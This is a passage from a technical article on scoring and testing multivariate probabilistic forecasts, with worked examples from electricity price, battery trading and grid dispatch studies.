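Researchers still disagree about how sensitive the energy score is to correlation. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) repeats the view that it is relatively insensitive, while *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) treats the question as open. *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026) points out that strict propriety guarantees only the location of the score's minimum. The score may rise slowly as forecasts move away from that minimum, and more slowly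 for errors in dependence than for errors in the marginals.

In a simulation in *WIRED* (2026), assuming independence left the CRPS unchanged but raised the energy score by 0.00017, with a reported uncertainty of 0.00004, and the variogram score by 0.00186, with an uncertainty of 0.00030. If these uncertainties are standard errors, the increases are about 4 and 6 standard errors respectively, so both are clear, and the problem is somewhat easier to detect with the variogram score.

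The energy score is a reasonable main score for a day's prices if the forecaster has several hundred days and at least 1,000 scenarios. The variogram score with $p=0.5$ is a useful addition, and the log score is a better one if the model has a density that the forecaster trusts. Forecasters should report a 1% improvement in the energy score with its standard error, because the percentage alone is hard to interpret.

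### Checking the quantity that matters

A joint score covers every kind of dependence, including kinds that don't affect the decision. Checking the one number the decision uses is more direct. The earlier coverage check on daily totals works just as well for the highest load or the spread between two hours.

The table returns to the two standard normal errors and shows the result when a forecaster gets only the dependence wrong.

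| Check | Correct forecast | Assumes 0, truth is 0.8 | Assumes 0.8, truth is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum falls inside its 90% interval | 90% | 78% | 97% |
| Difference falls inside its 90% interval | 90% | Almost 100% | 54% |
| Maximum falls below its forecast median | 50% | 62% | 36% |

With 90 days of data, the standard error of a 90% coverage rate is about 3 percentage points, so both errors in the difference would be obvious, and an understated sum usually would be too. For a battery, the forecaster should check the price spread between the hours the battery would have traded each day, with those hours chosen before the prices were known.

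Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, show that a joint score can be insensitive to large errors in dependence. They forecast five weather variables at each of 96 Korean stations, including station pressure and sea-level pressure, which rise and fall almost together. When they removed the correlations but kept the marginals, the energy score worsened by less than 1%, but the forecast standard deviation of the difference between the two pressures became 9 times as large one hour ahead and 32 times as large 48 hours ahead. The log score did reflect the loss of correlations, rising by 2.3 to 4.6 per station.

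A model can be right about a spread and still forecast joint extremes poorly. Yi and Seo also forecast the probability of rare weather that is both hot and dry, and at horizons of six hours or more, replacing the learned correlations improved the accuracy of that probability by 1.4% to 4.2%.

They also check the average of $(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$, which should equal the number of outcomes. This detects a covariance matrix that is too small or too large overall, but not a false assumption of independence. In the two-error example, the average under that assumption is 2 whatever the true correlation. If the forecaster assumes a correlation of 0.8 and the true correlation is zero, the average is 5.6.

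### Rank histograms

A *rank histogram* shows more than a coverage rate. Each day, the forecaster records the outcome's rank among the scenarios. The histogram of these ranks should be flat, like the histogram of probability levels.

To rank whole paths, the forecaster must first define "low" and "high". One method is to rank the outcome together with the scenarios separately for each hour, then average each path's ranks over the day. The forecaster then ranks these averages and records the outcome's position in the histogram.

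If the forecast understates positive dependence, high and low hours cancel out too often within each scenario, so the simulated daily averages are too close together. The actual day's average then ranks near the top or bottom of them too often, which makes the histogram U-shaped. If the forecast overstates dependence, too many scenarios are high or low throughout the day, so the actual average ranks near the middle too often and the histogram has a hump.

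Marginals that are too narrow also produce a U-shaped histogram, so the forecaster should check the histograms for single hours first. If those are flat but the average-rank histogram is U-shaped, the forecast has the wrong dependence between hours.

The average rank can miss errors that cancel, for instance when correlations are too high between neighbouring hours and too low between distant ones. Ranking paths by their total movement from hour to hour helps detect these errors. If the simulated paths have too little dependence between neighbouring hours, they are too jagged, and the actual path ranks low because it is smoother than most of them. If the simulated paths are too smooth, the actual path ranks high.

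### Testing whether a difference is real

The *Diebold–Mariano test* asks whether one forecast's average score is better by more than chance. For each day $t$, the forecaster calculates the difference $d_t$ between the two scores, and then

$$\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{h=1}^{m}w_h\hat\gamma_h,$$

where $T$ is the number of days, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_h$ is their covariance $h$ days apart. The weights $w_h$ usually fall towards zero as $h$ grows. Values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. (The formula printed by Ziel and Berk omits both the covariance terms and the division by $T$.)

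Including the covariance terms can change the test's conclusion. Suppose the daily differences over 400 days have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 1. Without the covariance terms, the statistic is 2.0. If differences on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further day, the variance of the mean triples and the statistic falls to 1.15. Such correlation is common when volatile periods last for weeks or when forecast horizons overlap.

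If both forecasts have the same marginals, the forecaster needs only this test on a joint score, because any difference in score must come from the copula. If the marginals also differ, a better joint score may come entirely from them and not from dependence.

Fissler and Hoga deal with this by testing in two steps. They first compare the marginal scores, then compare the copula scores only if the marginal scores do not differ significantly. They split the 5% risk of a false alarm equally between the steps, which raises the critical value in each to about 2.24 when the two differences are uncorrelated.

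The test was tried on five simulated returns with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The worse copula forecast used correlations up to 50% away from the true value, and the better one stayed within 10% of it. The entries show how often each step of the test found a difference.

| What differs | 150 days: marginals step | 150 days: copula step | 300 days: marginals step | 300 days: copula step |
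|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copulas only | 2% | 59% | 2% | 89% |
| Copulas only, both with poor marginals | 2% | 24% | 2% | 50% |
| Marginals only | 35% | 2% | 70% | 2% |
| Both | 35% | 28% | 71% | 24% |

The test rarely misidentifies which part of a forecast is at fault. But when the forecasts being compared have equally poor marginals, a difference between their copulas is much harder to detect, so it helps to fix the marginals first.

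Fissler and Hoga also compared seven models of five stock indices over 223 days in 2022. Two of the models had nearly equal marginal log scores, −13.80 and −13.85, but copula log scores of −1.33 and −1.11. In the test, the copula scores differed significantly but the marginal scores did not. A test on the joint log score would have shown only that the forecasts differed.

If the marginals step finds a difference, the procedure stops without reaching a conclusion about the copulas. The forecaster can then combine both copulas with the better set of marginals and repeat the comparison.

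## Testing whether modelled dependence improves decisions

A better joint score shows that a forecaster has described the dependence more accurately, but not that anyone would act differently or earn more. To find that out, the forecaster has to make each past decision twice, once with the modelled dependence and once without it, and compare the results.

### The matched-marginal comparison

In a *matched-marginal comparison*, both sets of scenarios contain exactly the same values for each outcome, so only the dependence can make the two decisions differ. The steps are:

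1. Choose the smallest gain that would justify the work, and set aside a test period that played no part in fitting the marginals or the copula.
2. For each day in the test period, draw scenarios from the joint forecast.
3. Copy the scenarios and shuffle each outcome's values separately. This removes the dependence and leaves the marginals identical.
4. Run the same optimiser, with the same settings, on both sets.
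5. Apply both decisions to the outcomes that actually occurred, and subtract one cost from the other.
6. Average these daily differences, and calculate a confidence interval that allows for correlation between days.
7. Repeat the test with more scenarios and new random draws.

The threshold is set before the test because a forecaster who has already seen a gain of 0.3% may decide that 0.3% is enough. If a firm spends 2 million euros a year on electricity and a joint model would cost 20,000 euros a year to build and maintain, the threshold is 1% of that spending.

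Shuffling removes the dependence only on average. The correlation between two shuffled columns of $m$ scenarios has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, which is 0.23 for 20 scenarios and 0.03 for 1,000.

Hirsch and Ziel do the reverse. They draw independent values for each hour, then rearrange them to follow the ranks of a second set of draws from the copula, so they can compare several copulas on the same values. Using the same values matters most for a risk-averse owner. With 2,500 scenarios, the average over the worst 10% of cases uses only 250, so a few extreme prices that appeared in one set but not the other could change the bids.

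A 2021 competition shows why both sets need the same optimiser. *Comparison and Evaluation of Methods for a Predict+Optimize Problem in Renewable Energy* (Bergmeir, de Nijs and colleagues, 2022) describes how teams forecast a university's electricity demand and solar output for a month, then scheduled its lectures and batteries. The winners had a larger forecast error than the runner-up (0.74 against 0.65 on a scaled measure), but their schedule cost 2% less. They optimised over six scenarios, while the runner-up used a single forecast. The two teams also set up the optimisation differently, so it is unclear how much the scenarios contributed. Another team would have had the second-lowest cost if it had not accidentally left out one of the two batteries.

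On many days both sets of scenarios may lead to the same plan, which makes the difference zero. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026) gives a condition that must hold for dependence to change the plan. If plan A costs 100 and plan B costs 103 under independence, dependence must be able to raise A's cost by more than 3 relative to B's. A forecaster comparing only a few plans can check this condition first and may not need the full test.

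The last step extends the earlier check for too few scenarios. Two runs with the same dependence model but newly generated scenarios should give nearly the same objective value, and their plans should cost nearly the same on the test days. The lecture notes in gamma-opt's *Quality measures for scenario trees* warn that either condition can hold without the other. If two such runs differ in cost by as much as the runs with and without dependence, the test needs more scenarios. In a portfolio problem, *Two-Stage Stochastic International Portfolio Optimisation under Regular-Vine-Copula-Based Scenarios* (2017) reports unstable results with fewer than 1,000 scenarios.

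For rare events, there may be no outcomes to test on. *Using a generative model for out-of-sample testing of two-stage stochastic programs* (2026) therefore uses 800 newly simulated floods to evaluate plans for protecting electricity substations in Texas. Such a test can reveal a plan that works well only on the scenarios used to optimise it, but not whether the modelled dependence is right, because the simulated floods have the correlations the modeller put in.

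### How long the test must run

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the daily paired differences and $\delta$ the gain to detect, both as a percentage of average cost. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent days is

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

If $\sigma$ is 5%, detecting a gain of 0.5% takes about 780 days, a little over two years. The table also shows the number of days needed when differences on neighbouring days are correlated and the correlation falls by a constant factor with each additional day between them.

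| True gain | Independent days | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 3,100 | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| 0.5% | 780 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 200 | 290 | 590 |
| 2% | 49 | 74 | 150 |

With one year of independent days, a forecaster can reliably detect only gains of about 0.7% or more.

The test is practical only if both plans are compared on the same days. Suppose daily costs have a standard deviation of 20%, and the costs of the two plans have a correlation of 0.97 because both are high on the same expensive days. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of about 5%. If the firm instead used one plan first and then the other, the test would need about 25,000 days with each.

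A gain that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter, so the forecaster should compare the whole confidence interval with the threshold. With 780 independent days, the interval extends about 0.35 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so an estimated gain of 0.1% would rule out a true gain of 0.5%. If the interval contains the threshold, the forecaster needs more data to tell whether the gain reaches it.

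To allow for correlation between days, the forecaster can use the variance formula from the Diebold–Mariano test or a *moving-block bootstrap*. In the bootstrap, the forecaster randomly draws blocks of consecutive days, with replacement, until they fill the test period, then recalculates the gain. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these gains give the interval. The blocks should be longer than the correlation lasts.

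The sample-size formula is less reliable when a few days dominate the total. One participant in the scheduling competition noted that, in the first phase, a single extreme demand reading raised the peak-load charge and hid much of the difference between ordinary and cautious schedules.

### A test on European grid data

Manoharan made a matched-marginal comparison in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*. The larger of the study's two grids has nine zones, each representing a different European country. In each hour, the operator schedules conventional power plants before knowing the wind and solar output. Afterwards, the operator can lower the plants' output for free or raise it at a penalty, and can send limited amounts of power between zones.

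The forecast for each zone is its output in the previous hour. For each test hour, Manoharan drew 20 of this forecast's past errors for each zone, keeping the errors of all zones from the same hour together. Shuffling each zone's 20 errors separately gave the independent scenarios.

Before running the test on real data, Manoharan set a threshold of reducing both cost by 1% and wasted renewable output by half a percentage point. A trial with extreme artificial dependence had produced a gain of about 4%. Real errors in different zones usually have correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3, so a smaller gain seemed likely.

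The test covered ten configurations, each run with three random seeds. Seven used between one and four times today's renewable output. The other three used three times today's output, with forecast errors two, four or eight times as large as in the data.

Modelling the dependence reduced the cost by at most 0.64%, and only when the errors were eight times their real size. With errors of realistic size, the saving was at most 0.5%. In three of the ten configurations the saving was indistinguishable from zero, and wasted renewable output hardly changed in any of them. The saving also depended heavily on the random draws. With errors twice their real size, it was 0.06%, 0.39% and 0.52% for the three seeds.

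The confidence interval for the largest gain ran from 0.23% to 1.05%, so the test did not quite rule out a 1% gain in that extreme case. The interval's width implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 5% of cost, as in the sample-size example.

Adding scenarios did not increase the gain. In the extreme case, it fell from 0.64% with 20 scenarios to 0.47% with 50, 0.34% with 100 and 0.21% with 200, where the interval included zero. So the gain with 20 scenarios was not small just because 20 are too few to represent the dependence.

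Manoharan then added a Gaussian copula with the same rank correlations as the past errors. The table shows the cost reduction compared with independent scenarios.

| Renewable output and forecast errors | Dependence from past errors | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|
| Today's output, real errors | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Twice today's output, real errors | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| Three times today's output, real errors | 0.16% | 0.16% |
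| Three times today's output, errors eight times as large | 0.65% | −0.90% |

In the last row, the Gaussian copula did worse than independence. Manoharan suggests, but has not verified, that the copula's lack of tail dependence caused this. That can't be the whole explanation, because independent scenarios contain even fewer joint extremes than a Gaussian copula with positive correlations. The evidence is also weak, because the interval for the loss runs from 0.03% to 1.78% and the result comes from only one of four configurations.

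A longer horizon made little difference either. With four periods, limits on how fast plants can change their output, and some spare capacity, the gain in the extreme case was 0.41%. But each period had its own independent scenarios, so this version still tested dependence only between zones, not over time.

The gains may be small largely because the links between zones have low capacity. If zones could not exchange any power, the total cost would be the sum of each zone's separate cost, and dependence between zones could not affect the plan. If they could exchange power freely, the operator would care about the total error. With nine equally uncertain zones and a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the standard deviation of that total is 61% higher than it would be if the errors were independent.

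Manoharan allowed each line to carry 10% of its rated capacity, and lines were full in about two-thirds of the test hours. Trials with 5%, 15% and 20% showed no clear pattern, but a grid with much freer exchange might give a different result. Day-ahead forecasts might too, as their errors are usually larger than those of hour-ahead forecasts. The study therefore supports separate forecasts for this kind of hourly scheduling, but provides little evidence about batteries or reserves for a whole region.

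Manoharan also reports a failed first attempt, in which the operator counted on each zone's mean output minus a multiple of its standard deviation. This rule does not use correlation, so the apparent effect of dependence was an artefact. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by giving the optimiser two sets of scenarios with the same marginals but very different dependence. If the plan is the same for both, the test cannot measure the value of dependence.

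### Training a forecast on costs

Manoharan compared the gain from dependence with the gain from *decision-focused training*, the end-to-end training described earlier. A neural network forecasts a mean and a standard deviation for each zone, and the operator counts on the mean minus one standard deviation. One version of the network is trained to minimise the energy score, and the other to minimise the cost of the resulting decisions.

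Training on cost saved 2.8% on a German grid with four zones, even though it made the energy score 18.5% worse. On the nine-zone grid it saved 3.3% with today's renewable output and 5.2% with twice as much. Recalculating the intervals with 24-hour blocks made them about two to three times as wide, but all the savings Manoharan rechecked remained significant. The main drawback is that training on cost took roughly 5 to 40 times as long.

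These savings come entirely from marginals that suit this decision better, because the operator's rule ignores correlations. Some of the savings may come from compensating for the rule itself. Subtracting exactly one standard deviation is rarely the cheapest choice, and a network trained on cost can correct for this by forecasting a standard deviation that is too large or too small. An operator who chose the best quantile of an accurate forecast might therefore get part of the saving without new training.

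### A comparison in which the marginals changed too

*Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings from joint forecasts. The researchers used electricity demand from a city in southern China at 11 points of a standard test grid. The operator schedules power plants and buys reserves a day ahead, then adjusts once demand is known. For each of three kinds of neural network that generate scenarios, the researchers compared 11 separate models, one for each point, with one joint model. The table shows the average cost in dollars with models trained for accuracy.

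| Type of model | Separate models | Joint model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 374,706 | 355,685 | 5.1% |
| Generative adversarial network | 372,536 | 354,610 | 4.8% |
| Diffusion model | 367,380 | 360,903 | 1.8% |

(Manoharan credits their joint forecasts with only 0.34 to 1.66 percentage points. Those figures measure something else, namely how much more the joint models gained from training on cost than the separate models did.)

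The table does not isolate the value of dependence, because a joint model is a different network from the 11 separate ones and its marginals differ too. Zhou and colleagues found that marginal accuracy was similar or slightly better with joint models, which suggests that dependence accounts for much of the saving. They could have tested this by shuffling the joint model's scenarios independently at each of the 11 points, which removes the dependence but keeps the marginals, and solving the problem again.

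A larger effect is plausible in this setting because demand in different parts of one city is strongly correlated, and reserves bought in advance can serve several points at once. Training the joint models on cost saved only a further 0.8% to 2.0%, as a share of the cost with a perfect forecast, so switching to joint models generally mattered more here than the training method.

The safety margin in the optimisation also affected the comparison. Zhou and colleagues set this margin by choosing a distance from the scenarios and minimising the cost under the worst distribution within it. When they reduced the distance, costs rose considerably with the separate models but stayed fairly stable with the joint ones. An operator who already plans very cautiously may therefore gain less from modelling dependence.

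### Why profit alone is a poor judge

Profit looks like the natural way to compare forecasts, and under one condition it is a proper score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows this for anyone who always takes the action with the lowest expected cost under their forecast. Let $L(P,a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ when outcomes follow the distribution $P$, and let $a_Q$ be the best action under forecast $Q$. Then

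$$L(P,a_Q)\ \ge\ L(P,a_P),$$

because $a_P$ is by definition the best action when $P$ is true. On average, then, no forecast can earn more than the true distribution.

A wrong forecast can earn a battery owner as much as the correct one. Hirsch and Ziel prove that battery profits are not a strictly proper score, because different forecasts can lead to the same bids. Even for a risk-averse owner, errors in spread and correlation can cancel each other out, as they can in the variogram score. The most profitable model for one battery may therefore do badly for a larger one.

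Profit is not a proper score when the owner follows a fixed trading rule instead of optimising. Hirsch and Ziel list seven studies that judge forecasts by the profits from limit orders at forecast quantiles, like the linked pair of orders described earlier, and prove that a forecast with too much spread can earn more from such orders than the correct one.

For example, suppose two independent prices have means of 50 and 100 euros and standard deviations of 10 euros, and the owner sets the buying limit at the 70% quantile and the selling limit at the 30% quantile. With the correct forecast, both orders execute 49% of the time and the expected gain is 29 euros. If the forecaster overstates both standard deviations as 20 euros, the buying limit rises and the selling limit falls, so both orders execute 73% of the time and the expected gain rises to 40 euros. If the price gap is smaller and prices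 are more volatile, these looser limits can allow too many loss-making trades and reduce the profit.

*Properization* (2018) describes a general remedy of scoring each forecast by the action that is best under it. In this example, an owner who chose the limits using the correct forecast would set them so wide that almost every trade went through, for an expected gain of about 50 euros. Exaggerating the spread would then bring no advantage.

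Average profit is also the wrong measure for risk-averse owners, who give up some profit for safety. For example, a trader who requires a positive CVaR might consider the earlier trade, which buys at 50 euros and sells at 80. A forecaster who assumes a correlation of 0.8 recommends the trade, while one who assumes independence recommends declining it. The trade earns 30 euros a day on average whatever the true correlation is, so the first forecaster would score higher on average profit even if the errors were independent and the trade too risky.

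A better measure follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. Each forecaster also states a threshold $a$, the loss that they expect to exceed on 5% of days. If the actual loss is $L$, the score for the day is

$$a+\frac{\max(L-a,\,0)}{0.05}.$$

Lower is better. The trade and threshold with the lowest expected score are also those with the best CVaR, so this score is proper by the same argument as before. In the example, it favours the right forecaster in both cases:

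| | True correlation 0.8 | True correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit from trading | 30 | 30 |
| Average score from trading | −4 | 67 |
| Average profit and score from declining | 0 | 0 |

The drawback is that it depends on rare bad days. Detecting the 4-euro advantage in the first column would take about 500 independent days.

### Cross-scoring the decisions

Comparing each model's forecast of its own profit with what it earned does not give a fair ranking, because the models choose different bids and some bids are easier to forecast than others. Hirsch and Ziel therefore hold the bids fixed and vary the forecast:

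1. Choose bids with the scenarios from model A.
2. Calculate the distribution of profit that each model forecasts for those bids.
3. Score these forecasts against the profit that the bids actually earned.
4. Use a Diebold–Mariano test to check whether any other model did significantly better than A.
5. Repeat with the bids from every other model.

If bids are chosen using model A but model B forecasts their profit better, A's estimate of their risk was probably wrong. For owners who maximise CVaR, Hirsch and Ziel score forecasts of CVaR and value at risk together, because no strictly proper score exists for CVaR alone.

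Cross-scoring can detect wrong dependence much faster than profits can. For the trade that buys at 50 and sells at 80, log scores of the daily profit over about 15 independent days would be enough to distinguish a model that assumes independence from one with the correct correlation of 0.8.

The method covers only the hours in which a model places bids. If a model recommends no trade, the profit is zero and every model forecasts it perfectly. The forecaster therefore can't tell from a model's own bids that it is too cautious, and has to test it on the trades that other models recommend.

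Hirsch and Ziel advise combining proper scores, checks of the decisions and realised profits. In their German backtest, the model that earned the most underestimated the risk of its own bids. Such a model's profits may come from taking more risk than the owner wanted.

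## Results from electricity trading and simultaneous auctions

Modelling dependence can change a trader's bids, the profit those bids earn, or only the trader's estimate of the risk. Few published trading studies separate these effects. Hirsch and Ziel come closest, because their backtest on German day-ahead prices compares forecasts that have the same marginal distributions but different dependence.

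The models were trained on prices from January 2015 to December 2018 and tested on the following five years, which include the European energy crisis. The main model gives each hour's price a Student-t distribution that depends on recent prices, fuel costs and the demand left after wind and solar output. Three versions of the joint forecast use these distributions. One treats the hours as independent, one links them with a single Gaussian copula for all days, and one uses a separate Gaussian copula for each weekday.

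| Dependence between hours | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score, $p=0.5$ | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.77 | 65.03 | 3.27 | 150.6 |
| One copula for all days | 10.77 | 62.73 | 2.60 | 116.3 |
| One copula per weekday | 10.77 | 62.72 | 2.59 | 116.6 |

Modelling the dependence cut the energy score by 3.5% and the variogram score by 21%. Using separate copulas for each weekday added almost nothing, and time-varying correlations likewise added little in the same researchers' intraday study. Better marginals improved the energy score more than modelling the dependence did. A simpler price model with correlated normal errors had an energy score of 77.3, much worse than the Student-t model with independent hours.

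### Bids and measured risk for a battery

The battery in the backtest holds 10 megawatt-hours, loses 5% of the energy when charging and another 5% when discharging, and takes one, two or four hours to fill. It can run one or two full cycles a day. Its owner maximises either expected profit or the average profit over the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of scenarios.

Modelling dependence could not change the bids of a risk-neutral owner, who maximises expected profit, because all three versions had the same expected prices. It did improve the estimated probability of each hour being the most expensive of the day, reducing the squared error from 0.69 to 0.64.

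Modelling dependence clearly improved the risk estimates for a risk-averse owner. Each set of scenarios implies a profit level that the owner should fall short of on a given share of days, such as 10%. The table compares that share with the share of days on which profit actually fell short. The last column uses the weekday copulas.

| Planned share of bad days | Battery | Actual share, independent hours | Actual share, modelled dependence |
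|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour, one cycle | 59% | 59% |
| 50% | 4 hours, two cycles | 57% | 57% |
| 25% | 1 hour, one cycle | 39% | 37% |
| 25% | 4 hours, two cycles | 39% | 36% |
| 10% | 1 hour, one cycle | 24% | 19% |
| 10% | 4 hours, two cycles | 22% | 16% |

(Like the variance formula with the wrong sign, the caption that Hirsch and Ziel give these results is misleading. It says that negative gaps mean too many bad days, whereas their text treats positive gaps that way. The text must be right, because one model has a gap of 22 percentage points at the 10% level, and no event can happen on −12% of days.)

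Modelling dependence made the most difference to an owner who planned for the worst tenth of cases, and none to one who planned for the worst half. It also made more difference for the longer-duration battery. At the 10% level, the share of bad days fell from 25% to 17% for a four-hour battery with one cycle a day, and from 24% to 19% for the one-hour battery. With more than 1,800 test days, each share has a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain falls this large.

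Even with modelled dependence, bad days came much more often than planned. The remaining gap probably comes partly from marginal distributions that were too narrow for the crisis years. The optimiser may also contribute, because it favours bids whose risk the scenarios happen to understate.

For the smaller batteries, modelling dependence changed the bids of risk-averse owners, but cross-scoring gave no clear evidence that the new bids were better. Cross-scoring compares how well different models forecast the profit from the same bids. With one-hour and two-hour batteries, the best profit forecasts for bids chosen using either version of the model, with or without dependence, came from the other version. The version used to choose the bids gave the best forecasts only with the four-hour battery.

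Hirsch and Ziel also tested linked limit orders at forecast quantiles. The orders executed less often than independence implied, and the versions with dependence predicted the execution rate most accurately. But the orders were set using only marginal forecasts, so all three versions produced the same orders and the same profit.

### Why the most profitable model had the wrong risk

The Student-t models earned the most when the owner maximised expected profit. When the owner instead maximised average profit over the worst 25% or 10% of cases, a model with a simpler price equation and resampled past errors earned more. Its marginal forecasts were worse, with a CRPS of 13.5 against 10.8, and it badly underestimated the risk. Bad days occurred about 32% of the time when the owner planned for 10%, and about 43% of the time when the owner planned for 25%.

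The extra profit probably came from trades that a well-calibrated model would have shown to be too risky. The model drew its errors from its own training data, where errors are usually smaller than on new days. This may partly explain its poor calibration.

The opposite happened with the crudest model, which forecasts tomorrow by drawing past days at random. It had by far the worst energy score, 291, but its very wide scenarios led to cautious bids. Bad days occurred 6% to 7% of the time instead of the planned 10%, and the risk-averse owner's average profit was high relative to its standard deviation. Ranking the forecasts by profit, with or without adjusting for risk, would not have identified the better one, as expected from the theory of profit as a score.

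### Why one trade a day exaggerates the value of dependence

Many battery studies allow only one purchase and one sale a day. Hirsch and Ziel compared this with up to 24 bids a day for a one-hour battery. Bids chosen to maximise expected profit earned exactly the same either way. Risk-averse owners earned more with the extra bids and had fewer days without a trade. The improvement was largest for the independent version and the model that draws past days at random, at the highest level of risk aversion.

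Suppose, for example, that four hours have an expected price of 50 euros and four later hours have an expected price of 80. Each price forecast error has a standard deviation of 20 euros, any two errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the battery loses no energy. The owner trades only if the average profit over the worst 10% of cases is positive.

| Bids allowed | Worst-10% average, assuming independence | Worst-10% average, true correlation |
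|---|---|---|
| One purchase and one sale | −20 | 8 |
| Volume split equally over all eight hours | 5 | 19 |

With one purchase and one sale, as in the earlier example, only an owner who knows the correlation trades, so modelling dependence seems to be worth 30 euros per megawatt-hour. If owners can split the volume, they trade and earn the same 30 euros whether or not they know the correlation, so modelling dependence adds no value. Splitting reduces the calculated risk even under a mistaken model, so an owner can reach a sensible decision without knowing the correlation.

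The benefit would be smaller if the extra hours had narrower price gaps. Still, a backtest should allow as many bids as the owner could place. Otherwise, a restriction that the market does not impose will make the independent forecast look worse than it is.

### The order of prices and correlated errors

For a risk-neutral battery owner, forecasts mainly need to rank the hours correctly by price. Le Roux-Tardif (2026) measured this in *Price Information Is Not Enough*, using 939 days of French day-ahead prices from 2024 to 2026. The battery in the study can deliver 1 megawatt for two hours, loses 15% of the energy over a full cycle and runs at most 1.5 cycles a day.

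| Information used for the bids | Annual revenue per megawatt, thousand euros |
|---|---|
| Exact prices | 61.1 |
| Correct order of the prices, but no price levels | 59.7 |
| Average price for that month and hour | 47.5 |
| Exact prices, with the day's cheapest and dearest swapped | 28.6 |

An owner using simple averages earned 78% of the revenue possible with perfect foresight. Knowing only the order of the prices brought in 90% of the remaining 13,600 euros. Swapping just two prices more than halved the revenue, because the owner then planned to sell in the cheapest period and buy in the most expensive one.

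Le Roux-Tardif then added random errors to the true prices, with a standard deviation of about 40 euros. One bidder took these noisy forecasts at face value, and another blended them with the monthly averages. Both earned less than a bidder who used the averages alone:

| Errors | Forecast at face value | Blended with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Independent between periods | 31.0 | 41.2 |
| Correlated within the day | 34.2 | 45.2 |

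The figures are again in thousands of euros a year. The correlated errors did less damage because an error that affects neighbouring periods equally does not change their order. Suppose two hours have a true price gap of 30 euros and errors with a standard deviation of 40. The forecast reverses their order 30% of the time if the errors are independent, and 12% of the time if they have a correlation of 0.8. The benefit is smaller for hours that are further apart. If the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring hours and decays at a constant rate, the forecast still reverses the order of hours eight apart 28% of the time.

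The experiment does not isolate the effect of correlation, since the correlated errors also varied in size from hour to hour. It also does not test a joint forecast, because Le Roux-Tardif changed how the errors actually behaved while the bidders used a single list of prices in every case.

The blending rule does suggest one way in which dependence could help even a risk-neutral owner. It treats each period separately, giving the forecast a weight that depends on how much prices usually differ from their monthly average. In the French data, the standard deviation of that difference is 39.2 euros, so with independent forecast errors of 40 euros the weight is about 49%. But suppose the differences have a correlation of 0.8 across the day. Most of a typical difference then raises or lowers all prices together and tells the owner nothing about their order. For the gaps between hours, the best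 weight is only

$$\frac{0.2\times39.2^2}{0.2\times39.2^2+40^2}=16\%.$$

Blending hour by hour would let about three times too much noise into the ordering. An owner who calculated expected prices from the correct joint distribution would, on average, do at least as well as one who ignored the forecast. Le Roux-Tardif did not test such a rule. Although a fixed schedule needs only expected prices, calculating them well may therefore require a model of dependence.

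### Selling wind and solar power in two markets

A company with wind and solar farms sells some of its forecast output a day ahead, then sells the rest or buys back any shortfall in the intraday market. Its output and the prices in the two markets are statistically dependent. *Arbitrage in short-term electricity markets* (Maciejowska and Nitka, 2026) simulates such a company in Germany from July 2019 to June 2023.

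They randomly split a year of past days into two parts, fit their models on one part and record the forecast errors on the other. They then add these errors to the new forecasts to create scenarios, and repeat this with 20 different splits. Because they keep the errors for output and both prices from the same hour together, the scenarios preserve the dependence between them within that hour.

The company uses the scenarios to choose what share of forecast output to sell a day ahead. The table compares three ways of choosing this share with the common practice of selling the entire forecast. Profits are hourly averages in euros.

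| Choice of share | Profit, 2019–21 | Worst-10% average, 2019–21 | Profit, 2021–23 | Worst-10% average, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire forecast a day ahead | 4.24 | −3.43 | 27.87 | 1.37 |
| Highest median profit | 4.42 | −3.65 | 29.06 | 1.82 |
| Highest worst-10% average | 4.33 | −3.32 | 28.65 | 1.83 |
| Highest ratio of mean profit to standard deviation | 4.29 | −3.59 | 28.28 | 1.82 |

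The new strategies raise profit by about 1% to 4%. Maciejowska and Nitka conclude that the strategies also reduce risk, but in the first two years only one of the three improved the average of the worst 10% of outcomes.

These gains do not measure the value of dependence, because the benchmark is a fixed rule and not the same strategy with independent scenarios. The profit formula suggests that dependence contributed little to the largest gain. If $\hat r$ is forecast output, $r$ actual output, $q$ the share sold a day ahead, and $D$ and $I$ the day-ahead and intraday prices, the hourly profit is

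$$q\hat r(D-I)+rI-10r,$$

where 10 euros is the running cost per megawatt-hour. As in the earlier case of a single imbalance price, the product of the two uncertain quantities, $rI$, does not depend on the decision. A company that maximises expected profit should therefore sell everything in the market with the higher expected price. The strategy in the second row used the median instead of the mean but behaved in just this way, choosing the intraday market in 51% of cases and the day-ahead market in the rest.

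Dependence matters for the other two strategies, which usually split the sales, because it affects both the risk of a shortfall and the risk from the gap between the two prices. Comparing forecasts with the same marginal distributions but different dependence could have measured this effect.

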